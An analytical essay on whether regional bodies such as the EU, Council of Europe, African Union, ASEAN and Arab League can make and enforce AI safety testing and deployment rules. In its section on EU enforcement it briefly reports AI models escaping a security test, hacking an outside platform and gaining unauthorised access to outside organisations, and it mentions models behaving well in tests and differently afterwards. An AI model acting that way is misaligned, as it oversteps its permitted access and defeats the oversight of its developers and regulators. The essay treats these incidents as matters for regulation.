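# Can regional organisations become effective venues for AI safety rules?

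## What regional organisations are, and what an AI safety rule would ask of them

A regional organisation is a standing body that states from one part of the world create by treaty or charter. It holds its own meetings and usually has a secretariat, a permanent staff that prepares and follows up member states' decisions. Examples include the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union and the League of Arab States (Arab League). States founded these three for purposes such as keeping peace between neighbours, promoting trade and protecting newly won independence, but all three have recently adopted documents on artificial intelligence.

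Most of those documents are soft law: guides, strategies, declarations and charters that states endorse but have no legal duty to follow. A binding rule is one that a state or company is legally obliged to follow, whether or not anyone enforces it. Regional organisations often make binding rules by treaty. A treaty binds a state only after the state ratifies it, which means formally accepting the obligation after signing, and a government can put this off for years.

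### Direct law and members' consent

The European Union can pass regulations, such as its 2024 AI Act, that put duties directly on companies in all its member states. National parliaments don't have to turn these regulations into national law first. Most other regional organisations act through their members' consent. Ministers or heads of government reach an agreement, each state decides what to enact at home, and companies have a duty only once a national law creates one. This difference matters for AI because private companies build most of the leading models.

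ASEAN depends heavily on consent. Under Article 20 of ASEAN's *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007), the members decide by consultation and consensus. If they cannot reach consensus, the ASEAN Summit of heads of state and government may decide how to take that decision. This does not clearly remove a member's veto, because the Summit consists of the same governments and the Charter gives it no separate voting rule. Article 21 is more useful to a willing majority because it lets members carry out economic commitments flexibly, including by a formula called "ASEAN Minus X", under which some states go ahead without the others. All members must first agree to use the formula.

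Whether an AI rule could use that formula would depend on how its drafters framed it. The January 2026 reprint of the Charter (ASEAN, 2007) lists eleven member states and places the meeting of digital ministers in the organisation's economic branch. Drafters could reasonably classify a digital trade commitment with AI clauses as economic, but that label would be harder to justify for a free-standing rule on dangerous models.

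ASEAN's members must also implement their agreements themselves. Article 5 of the Charter requires them to take all necessary measures, including domestic legislation, to meet their membership obligations, while Article 2 commits them not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. The Secretary-General, who heads the secretariat in Jakarta, monitors progress and reports to the Summit every year, but has no power under the Charter to penalise a member. Serious breaches of the Charter go to the Summit, where the offending government also has a seat.

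The African Union has stronger powers on paper. Under the Constitutive Act of the African Union, both the Assembly of heads of state and the Executive Council of ministers decide by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority of the member states, so a few reluctant governments cannot block a decision. Science and technology fall within the Executive Council's remit. The Assembly must ensure that all members comply, and Article 23 allows sanctions against a state that does not, such as cutting its transport and communications links with other members. These provisions make sense only if decisions bind the states. But no article of the Act gives the Union's decisions direct force in national law, so a developer that ignored an Assembly decision would break no rule until a member state had legislated. The Commission, the Union's secretariat, has only the functions that the Assembly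 gives it.

The Arab League's rules are harder to establish because its members changed them in 2005. Under Article 7 of the *Pact of the League of Arab States*, its 1945 founding text, unanimous decisions bound every member and majority decisions bound only the states that accepted them. Each state was to carry out both kinds of decision according to its own system of government. A summit in Algiers replaced this article in March 2005, and Mahmassani (2005) sent the new text to the UN Security Council on the League's behalf in *Letter dated 18 April 2005 from the Permanent Observer*. Under the new text, the League's councils seek consensus. If they fail, they postpone the matter to the next session, or to an extraordinary session within a month if it is urgent. If they still can't reach consensus, they vote, and a substantive resolution needs the support of two thirds of the states present.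 A quorum is two thirds of the membership, so a meeting needs fifteen of the 22 members, and ten of those fifteen can pass a resolution.

The replacement article does not specify whom a decision binds. The same summit left "the obligation to implement decisions" for foreign ministers and the secretariat to define later. The amendments were to take effect once a majority of members had ratified them. Open Society Foundations' *The League of Arab States* (2015), a manual for civil society groups, treats them as part of the Charter, which suggests that enough members did so. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, still quotes the Charter on majority decisions, apparently from the older text. It is therefore unclear whether a vote binds the states that lose it. This may matter little in practice, since the Council on Foreign Relations also finds that the League cannot compel members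 to comply with its resolutions. According to Open Society Foundations, summits have worked by consensus since 2000, the Arab Parliament can only make recommendations, and the planned Arab Court of Justice did not yet exist in January 2015.

The manual also describes a less formal way for the League's decisions to take effect, which does not require a binding vote. The League's ministerial councils, including one for communications, bring together ministers who hold the same post in their own governments. Those ministers can then carry out at home what they have agreed. The justice ministers have also adopted model laws to guide national legislation.

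### Why look to regions at all

*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why a single global rule is unlikely, even though one would seem natural when a developer can offer the same model in most countries at once. The first is rivalry between states. No government stands above them to enforce a bargain, and the United States and China both treat AI as a source of economic and military advantage. At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, a Chinese delegate said that US export controls were undermining the prospects for cooperation. The second is that international institutions now have more participants, harder problems and overlapping mandates, and have been slow to adapt.

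Some politicians and company leaders have proposed a global AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets standards for nuclear material and checks compliance. Roberts and colleagues consider this unworkable. Nuclear technology depends on physical materials that inspectors can control, and AI has no bottleneck quite like that. States also disagree about what counts as harm from AI, and the new body would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work.

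AI instead has a "regime complex", the academic term for many overlapping institutions that share a field with none in charge. These include the OECD, the G7, UNESCO, the Council of Europe and private standards bodies. Roberts and colleagues call the present complex weak because its parts mostly work in isolation, but they would rather strengthen it than replace it. Their precedent is climate policy. After the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed to produce a meaningful global agreement, efforts shifted towards action by states, local governments and companies at many levels, informed by a shared scientific panel. When talks stall in one forum, they can continue in another. However, governments can shirk their promises under this arrangement, and companies can "forum shop" by picking whichever body has the standards they like best.

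Global talks have not made this assessment out of date. Louisa Tomar of the Center for International Private Enterprise wrote in the Diplomatic Courier in April 2026 that global AI governance had largely stalled and that the recent summit in India had produced only more voluntary commitments. Digital Watch's *Global AI governance and emerging regulatory approaches* likewise finds that UN processes promote dialogue and shared principles but do not set binding global rules.

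Regional organisations fit naturally into a regime complex, though Roberts and colleagues do not argue for them specifically. The main argument for them is size. A developer can give up its customers in Laos or Brunei far more easily than its customers in all of Southeast Asia, so small states that apply one rule together can ask for more than each could alone. Tomar makes a commercial version of this argument, that regional rules create larger, more predictable markets and lower the cost of compliance. But she wants those rules to focus more on creating markets than on imposing constraints, which would include a duty to test models.

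Each additional member brings more customers but also another government that has to agree, and under a consensus rule the most reluctant government can decide how strict the rule is. A deeper objection is that regional rules may add little to the control of the most dangerous models. Roberts and colleagues suggest that, because so few places have the capacity to develop and regulate AI, an agreement between China, the EU and the United States might be enough to reduce the key risks. Rules from Africa, Southeast Asia or the Arab world would then matter more for how people in those regions use AI. But Roberts and colleagues also find little consensus among the three powers on what to do, which leaves room for others to act first.

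### What the rules would require

AI safety rules mainly concern frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time. An evaluation requirement obliges a developer to test a model or system for specified dangers or failures and show the results to an authority. Under a US executive order of October 2023, for example, companies building some highly capable models had to tell the government what their safety tests had found, according to Digital Watch. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

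A deployment requirement sets conditions for releasing or using a system, such as safeguards, registration, incident reporting or official approval. For example, China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require companies to carry out a security assessment before offering such services to the public. An assessment is also a form of test, so deployment and testing requirements can overlap. But the Chinese measures make the assessment a condition of release, whereas the American order required developers to report and did not make release depend on the government's approval.

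The dangers fall roughly into misuse and loss of control. A capable model might help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks. It might also act against its developers' intentions, or behave well in tests and differently afterwards. An evaluation can reveal dangerous abilities before millions of people have the model, and conditions on deployment can limit who uses it and require the company to report when something goes wrong. Governments disagree about which dangers come first. Roberts and colleagues found that Britain gave more weight to long-term safety risks and the EU to harms that already occur, such as bias. A regional body would have to choose what to test for, because tests have to target specific dangers. The Chinese measures also deal with the accuracy of output and the sources of training data. A region could copy the form of such a rule without testing whether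 a model can help someone build a weapon.

### Five conditions for an effective rule

Whether a regional body could make either requirement work depends on its legal authority, technical capacity, access to models, market leverage and enforcement. Legal authority is the power to bind companies, or at least to oblige member states to bind them, and a body without it can only recommend testing.

Technical capacity means having the people and computing power to run tests, or to judge whether a company's own tests were adequate. Many governments have set up an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and researches their risks. A region without one can borrow capacity through mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts another's tests or approvals instead of repeating them. The region then also accepts the other authority's choice of which dangers to test for and in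 which languages, and a test run in English can miss a failure that appears in Swahili or Malay.

Even a skilled tester learns less from using the public product than from examining the model before release, with its safeguards switched off. Developers control that kind of access, and they grant it on their own terms unless a law requires them to provide it.

Market leverage is the pressure a jurisdiction can put on a company that wants to keep selling there. The EU has so much of it that its rules influence what companies do elsewhere, a pattern known as the "Brussels effect". If a jurisdiction with a smaller market threatens to exclude a product, the company may leave. Leverage is weaker still over models that anyone can download, because a ban on sales does not remove the copies.

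Enforcement means that somebody can detect a breach and respond to it, for instance by imposing a fine or ordering a product off the market. In an organisation that works by consent, this job falls to national regulators. Their strength varies from state to state, so a company could deal mainly with the weakest.

### The case for voluntary rules

Legal authority and enforcement may not be essential. Roberts and colleagues point out that, over time, legislators write some voluntary standards into law, while others become such common practice in an industry that companies have to comply anyway. Expert bodies with no legal power can put pressure on governments by publishing rankings and indicators. The article also cites research on climate pledges, which found that the boldest pledges were also the most credible. Members of a regional organisation can adopt a guide in a fraction of the time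 a treaty takes and revise it when the technology changes. By contrast, states have historically been slow to ratify the Council of Europe's binding conventions.

The record of voluntary AI rules is poor. All members of the G20 endorsed fairness in AI, yet for facial recognition this principle pointed towards bans in the EU and was compatible with ethnic-recognition technology in China. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. When Roberts and colleagues wrote, fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO on the policy tools for carrying it out, and the others faced no consequences. In companies' own initiatives, the firms that would write strict protections have the least to gain from them. The digital rights group Access Now left one such initiative, the Partnership on AI, in 2020 after concluding that it had not changed its corporate members' attitudes.

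These failures concern broad principles, and a narrow voluntary commitment to test a particular model for a particular danger might do better. If a developer submits a model for testing because of a regional guide, or a member state copies the guide into its own law, the guide has changed behaviour and the voluntary approach has worked in that case, even though the regional body could not compel anyone.

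## The European Union and the Council of Europe: regional bodies with binding AI law

Two regional organisations in Europe have gone beyond soft law on AI. In 2024 the European Union, which has 27 member states, passed the AI Act, putting duties directly on companies. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation whose 46 members include every EU state, finished a treaty on AI the same year. The treaty creates duties only for the governments that ratify it.

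The AI Act covers many kinds of AI, from chatbots to software that sorts job applications. Its strictest rules for developers of frontier models concern general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights.

### Which models the strictest rules cover

Nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model is before studying it, so the Act uses computing power as a first screen. If a developer uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model carries systemic risk. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The Commission, the EU's executive, accepts a common way of estimating the total:

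training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. It may need this power more often as training methods improve, because developers can then get the same abilities from less computing. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. In a separate answer about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves,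 the Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it counts as a systemic-risk model. Developers who let anyone download their models are not exempt from the systemic-risk rules, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

### What developers have to do

RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the central provision, Article 55. Developers must evaluate their models with up-to-date, standardised methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development, release or use. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

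Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. Most of that detail is in the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Drafting began with nearly 1,000 participants, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*. Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer writes down what levels of risk it will accept, then tests the model for dangers such as help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It compares the results with those levels and normally sends the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code sets deadlines for a first report on an incident: two days for serious disruption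 of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

Developers must obey Article 55 whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) explains that signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, while developers that do not sign must show compliance in some other way. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The European Commission says that most of the relevant companies have signed. This voluntary guide, backed by law, has attracted the leading developers, though the benefits of signing make it hard to know how many would have joined without the law.

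The EU therefore requires evaluation and sets several requirements for deployment, but it does not require official approval. The developer judges whether the risk is acceptable and then releases the model. The AI Office can challenge that judgement, usually after the model is in use.

### How the AI Office can intervene

The AI Office prefers to start with informal discussions. If these do not settle the matter, the Commission can demand documents and other information under Article 91 of the AI Act. The demand includes a deadline and the possible fines.

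If the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, the AI Office can test the model under *Article 92*, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. It can require access to the model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to run the tests.

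Article 93 then allows the Commission to ask the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The developer may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

A company can be fined for ignoring these demands, which the Act calls "requests". ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the ceiling as 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore pay up to €1.5 billion. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It can fine a company for refusing access or giving misleading information as well as for breaking the safety rules, so a company that hides a bad test result risks a fine for that alone.

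A recall would work best on a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can cut off European users. It would not reach copies that people have already downloaded.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Developers' duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests went out on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The Commission said on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new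 AI powers* (2026) describes the letters as a step before any formal investigation.

In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. After these disclosures, a Commission spokesman told AI companies on 11 September to get their house in order and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

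Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in late November, confirms that both companies received them. The companies had to describe every case in which a model had escaped containment, state whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had since changed. A body with only soft law could have asked the same questions but could not have threatened a fine for a false or incomplete answer.

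The Commission has not announced a fine or a recall under these powers, so nobody knows how well the later steps work. The Act also may not cover the two incidents. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites argue that this puts the companies' tests outside the AI Office's authority.

Article 55, however, expressly includes risks that arise from a model's development, and the Commission's FAQ extends developers' duties to some internal uses, such as running a model in a process essential to a service for customers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The courts have not settled the question. If the lawyers are right, the EU has strong powers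 over models on sale but much weaker ones over a model that escapes from a laboratory before release.

### Whether the AI Office has enough people

Virkkunen told the European Parliament before enforcement began that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain considers the planned staff and budget inadequate. It recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. That is about four times the size of the safety unit, though other units also do some of this work.

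The AI Office is trying to make up part of the shortfall with outside experts. In July 2026, it and experts from 19 organisations discussed a system for scoring evaluators on their skills and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Independence matters because developers often choose and pay the people who test their models.

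A more ambitious idea is embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with much the same access as employees. They could examine internal models and unpublished incident records. The AI Office will hold a workshop on this in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* leaves open, among other things, how long evaluators should stay and what a company may stop them from publishing. Embedded evaluation is still a proposal, and the Act does not clearly require developers to accept such evaluators before releasing a model.

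### The digital omnibus, and criticism of cost and delay

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so more than five years passed before it could enforce the rules on frontier models. Other parts of the Act will take longer. An amending law, the "digital omnibus" on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It postponed the main rules for "high-risk" systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include software for analysing CVs, marking exams or assessing loan applications. The rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

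The omnibus did not postpone the duties for models with systemic risk. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a longer pause of two years, arguing that complex and overlapping rules were damaging Europe's competitiveness. Supporters of the postponement were also concerned that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow did not yet exist. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* cites the wish to have standards and guidelines ready first. Agence Europe's *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation* reports that 31 civil society groups urged the Commission in September 2025 to keep to the timetable.

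The missing standards were a real problem, since companies can't plan their compliance around unfinished documents. But the people whose job and loan applications these systems assess will now wait another 16 months for protection. The cost argument is weaker for frontier models, because the computing threshold limits the heaviest duties to a small group of developers that already spend enormous sums on training. Other regions should still expect the technical work to take years after a law passes, and few of them have standards bodies as well resourced as Europe's.

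### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. States that join must adopt or maintain measures to keep the use of AI consistent with those three values. For example, people whose rights an AI system has seriously affected must be able to get information about it and challenge the result. Each state must also have an independent body to oversee compliance.

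These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, a state can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". This compromise came out of negotiations that included the United States and ten other countries from outside the organisation, some of which did not want the treaty to regulate companies directly. The convention also excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect national security.

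Article 16 comes closest to an AI safety rule. States must ensure that the risks of AI systems are identified, assessed and reduced, and must require testing before first use "where appropriate". The article doesn't name any dangerous capabilities, set a computing threshold or require anyone to show the results to an authority. It is not an evaluation requirement by the definition used here.

The form of the treaty explains much of this. A framework convention sets general aims and leaves the details to each state, which makes it easier for countries with different legal systems to join. The negotiators were also concerned mainly with how AI affects people's rights, and the Council of Europe has no technical agency that could examine a model. The convention's own follow-up consists of reports from its parties to a conference where each is represented, including any from outside the Council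 of Europe. States that disagree about what the convention means are supposed to negotiate.

Ten parties signed the convention on the first day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Canada, Japan and Switzerland were among those that followed in early 2025. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. None had done so by mid-2025. The convention would change little for EU member states, because the EU intends to implement it mainly through the AI Act.

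### How the two bodies measure up

Legal authority is the one of the five conditions that the EU most clearly meets, at least for models on its market. It has a legal right to access those models and can fine companies that refuse. Its technical capacity is more limited, and it has been enforcing its rules for only a few months.

The EU has market leverage because about 450 million consumers live under one set of rules. Companies still sometimes keep products out of this market. In 2024 Meta chose not to offer EU users AI models that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation.

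The Council of Europe's AI convention binds only the governments that ratify it. The Council has no model testers, no right of access, no market of its own and no power to fine developers. Its approach is still easier to copy than the EU's, because states can agree on a treaty without giving up control of their own laws. Non-European countries can also join the convention. Regional organisations that work by consent could adopt a similar treaty, but it would protect people from dangerous models only if national governments then wrote and enforced the testing rules.

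To reproduce the AI Act, a region would need features that the EU built long before anyone proposed regulating AI. EU governments can pass most directly applicable regulations by a qualified majority, together with the European Parliament, so one reluctant state can't block them. In the single market, one decision from Brussels can affect a company's sales in 27 countries. The EU also has a court that can overturn or change the Commission's fines and penalise member states that fail to apply EU law. ASEAN has no comparable court, and the African Union's human rights court hears cases against states, not companies.

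## The African Union's AI strategy and its power to carry it out

The African Union has 55 member states and no AI law of its own. Its main AI document is the Continental AI Strategy, which ministers on its Executive Council adopted in Accra, Ghana, in July 2024. The strategy is soft law and creates no duties for companies.

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is primarily a plan for economic development, and it presents AI as a way to improve farming, health care, schools and public services. It estimates that Africa could gain $110 billion to $220 billion a year if the continent captured 5% of the growth that the consultancy McKinsey expected from generative AI. The section on safety and security takes up about two of the strategy's more than sixty pages.

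### How the Union drafted it

The work began in 2019, when the Union's committee on communications called for a working group to study, among other things, a common African position on AI. In 2023 the same committee approved an outline, and the Executive Council told the Commission to speed up the full text. The Commission held online consultations in April 2024 on AI's benefits, its risks and ethics, the capabilities Africa needed to build, and cooperation between countries. Ministers adopted the strategy three months later.

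The final stage of work on the African Union's AI strategy took about eight months, compared with roughly three years for the EU's AI Act. The drafters could move quickly partly because a government or company that ignored the strategy would face no penalty.

UNESCO provided technical support for the strategy, and its staff worked on the text with officials from the African Union, smaller regional organisations and the UN Economic Commission for Africa. The strategy recommends UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment, a method for judging how an AI system affects people and societies.

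### Focus areas and timetable

The strategy's summary lists five focus areas: gaining the benefits of AI, reducing its risks, building infrastructure and skills, cooperating across borders, and attracting investment. The main text adds governance and regulation as a sixth. The strategy divides the work into fifteen "action areas", one of which is adopting technical standards for the safety and security of AI systems.

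The strategy's timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. In the first phase, from 2025 to the end of 2026, the Union and its members were to create governance frameworks, write national strategies, raise money, train staff, appoint an advisory board and designate centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027, and a second phase, for the core projects, starts in 2028.

### What the strategy says about safety and testing

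The strategy's safety section defines a safe and secure AI system largely in terms of ordinary computer security. Unauthorised people should have no access, data should not leak, and someone should find and contain any breach quickly. A model could meet this definition and still give anyone who asked accurate instructions for making a weapon.

The section's wider list of threats draws on a British government paper to cover digital dangers such as cyberattacks and fraud, political ones such as fabricated media, and physical ones that arise as generative AI becomes part of infrastructure and military systems. It adds autonomous weapons and the danger that a military AI system could help start a conflict by wrongly predicting one. Elsewhere the strategy recommends that the Commission lead Africa's part in global debates on the "existential risks of AI". But it does not mention testing whether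 a model could help with biological weapons or escape its developers' control.

The section then proposes an expert group on AI and peace, a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, stronger national cybersecurity, and an annual conference. Standards are one of the fifteen action areas, but the section contains no technical standards and does not specify which body would write them.

The governance chapter goes further and proposes a regional AI Ethics Board, independent of governments and companies, to review applications from research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. Read literally, this means the board would review a model before it was built. The EU may already require developers to notify the Commission at that stage, but not to apply for approval. However, the African Union's strategy does not define "large-scale",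 give the board power to refuse applications or oblige anyone to apply. Nearly all developers of frontier models are outside Africa, and they would have little reason to submit their plans to a board that could not stop them.

Governments could carry out some of the other proposals more easily. They could keep public registers of the AI systems in use, with details of incidents and how to complain, and reward people who find flaws through adversarial testing (red-teaming). The education chapter recommends that national authorities and institutions check AI systems before schools use them, and the governance chapter suggests that countries may lack rules for approving AI as a medical device. A government that put any of the registers, school checks or medical approvals into law would have a deployment requirement. None of these measures is aimed specifically at frontier models, though a chatbot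 for schools may well run on one.

### Who has to do what

The strategy gives the Commission mostly planning and convening work. The Commission is to write a five-year implementation plan, organise research on AI's risks, host the annual safety conference, set up the expert group and seek funding. The strategy also proposes model AI laws that member states could adapt. These would be especially useful for safety, because a country with few specialists could start from a finished text.

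The strategy leaves the harder tasks to member states, which are to write national AI strategies, pay for much of the work, train specialists and develop rules for the safety of "advanced and complex AI Systems". With the Union's support, they are also to establish independent bodies that enforce standards and offer redress to people harmed by AI. The strategy calls on companies to invest in AI and help Africa build datasets, computing power and skills, but not to test their products.

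On paper, the African Union could demand more of its members than its AI strategy does, because the Executive Council can decide by a two-thirds majority and the Assembly can punish states that ignore its decisions. But a state can break a decision only if it requires something specific, and almost everything in the strategy is a recommendation. The strategy also sets no date by which a member must have an AI law or a testing body.

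### What exists at the end of 2026

The number of national strategies has grown. In mid-2024 the Union counted six countries with a separate AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Paul Kimumwe, writing for CIPESA, an African digital rights group, names twelve countries with an AI policy or strategy, including Kenya, Nigeria and Ethiopia. The two lists together cover fourteen of the 55 members, and the true total is higher because Kimumwe does not name every country. He also lists six that were still working on theirs. Gabon was also still working on its strategy in November 2026, when officials and development partners had just reviewed a draft, according to *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026).

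It is hard to know how much of this growth the Union caused. Kimumwe dates Ghana's strategy to 2022, but the Union did not count it in 2024, so they evidently used different criteria for their lists. Kenya's strategy and Egypt's latest both came out in 2025, after the continental one, but Egypt already had a strategy from 2021.

Laws and regulators are further behind. Kimumwe reports that many governments rely on their data protection, communications and cybersecurity laws, and urges them to pass laws specific to AI. Many of the existing and proposed oversight bodies are not operating yet, or lack a clear mandate and enough money. Rwanda divides oversight between an office in its technology ministry, the utilities regulator and the cybersecurity authority. If a model proved dangerous, the three would first have to agree which of them was in charge.

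Kenya has estimated that its AI strategy would cost 152 billion shillings (about $1.2 billion) over five years, but its 2026/27 budget set aside no money for it. Most of the other countries have not estimated what their strategies would cost.

The Commission has an advisory group on AI, governance, peace and security, which roughly matches the expert group that the strategy proposed. The Commission also held a policy conference with the Ethiopian government in Addis Ababa in May 2025. In February 2026 the Assembly named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, the Union's champion for AI and digital health. But when ministers discussed AI in April 2026, with eight months of the first phase left, the Commission had still not finished the common African position or set up an AI fund. The ministers asked it only to "explore" a centre of excellence.

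The Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, helped draft the strategy. It also published a report on AI and economic development with the Union's panel on emerging technologies in 2021. The agency may struggle to take on much more work. In February 2026 the Executive Council gave it until April to justify some suspended recruitments, according to the African Union's *Decisions* (2026).

The 2027 review is meant to refine the strategy's indicators and improve how the Union and its members carry it out. Governments will have to supply much of the evidence, as they are supposed to track their own budgets and targets. The Union also plans an index of AI readiness and a public dashboard. Its leaders have chosen new technologies and air transport as the official theme for 2027, so AI should get some attention from heads of state that year. They could use the review to add a testing standard, but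 the strategy doesn't require them to consider one.

### The Peace and Security Council's communiqué of April 2026

The Peace and Security Council, which has fifteen elected member states, is the Union's body for preventing and ending conflicts. It discussed AI in June 2024 and March 2025. On 16 April 2026 it met at ministerial level, chaired by Ethiopia's foreign minister, and adopted twenty paragraphs on AI.

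Most of the firm instructions in the African Union's *Communiqué* (2026) are for the Commission, which must finish the common African position, speed up the AI fund, report periodically on new risks and recommend regulation. The Commission must also gradually add AI tools to the Union's early warning system for conflicts. The Council asked member states to carry out the Continental AI Strategy faster and encouraged a network of national AI centres.

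The Council supported the "progressive development" of governance frameworks or a charter, consistent with humanitarian law and meaningful human control. Algeria's minister for startups had called for a single continental framework at the meeting, according to APS's *Algeria calls for continent-wide AI governance framework* (2026). The text the Council adopted is looser and has no deadline. The Digital Policy Alert database classifies the communiqué as a declaration on "design and testing standards", but the communiqué contains no standards or tests.

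One paragraph could affect access to models because in it the Council calls for industrial policies that promote source code disclosure, data storage within Africa and technology transfer. The Council's aim is to help African countries catch up, whereas the EU can demand source code to check whether a model is safe. A government might use the same disclosure for both purposes. But source code alone reveals little about how a model behaves, so testers would also need to run the trained model.

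In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Solomon Ayele Dersso and Previne Habu (2026) of Amani Africa, a research group in Addis Ababa, welcome the communiqué as a move away from the uncritical optimism of the Council's first meeting on AI. But they also want the Council to pay more attention to autonomous weapons, facial recognition, jobs and the water and electricity that data centres use. The communiqué mentions the "potential weaponization of AI" and human control but proposes no specific limit on autonomous weapons, which is a surprising gap for a security body.

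### How far the Council's powers reach

The Council adopted the communiqué under Article 7 of its founding protocol, which lists its powers, including authorising peacekeeping missions and imposing sanctions after a coup. The last item lets the Council decide other issues that affect peace, security and stability in Africa. The Union's members have agreed in the same article to accept and implement the Council's decisions.

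The Council has interpreted this remit broadly and has not limited its discussions to military AI. Its April text covers startups, African languages and electricity supply. According to a separate African Union *Communiqué* (2026), it had devoted a meeting on 9 March to women's leadership, AI and violence carried out through technology.

A binding rule would need a closer connection to security. The Council could plausibly tell members to keep a model off their networks if armed groups were using it to carry out cyberattacks. It could perhaps also require tests of whether models can help with such attacks. It would have a much weaker case for regulating software that sorts job applications or gives medical advice. Even a decision well within its remit would bind only states, not companies.

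In April 2026 the Council asked, encouraged and advocated rather than trying to use this power, so governments remain free to do nothing. The communiqué is still useful to governments that already want to regulate AI, because they can present a national testing rule as part of an agreed African policy.

### Ninety-nine documents and few obligations

*Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025), written for the Bennett School of Public Policy at the University of Cambridge, examined 99 African Union policy documents and public statements on AI from 2017 to 2024. It found that most were communiqués or broader digital policies, with non-binding mandates, overlapping drafts and poor coordination. The exceptions were the Continental AI Strategy and a handful of directives.

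The later record supports him. Turobov notes a 2018 proposal for a Pan-African charter on ethical AI, and eight years later the Peace and Security Council was again advocating a charter or framework. In 2019 the communications committee asked for work on a common African position. In April 2026 the Council was still asking for a common position, though one focused on peace, security, democracy and development.

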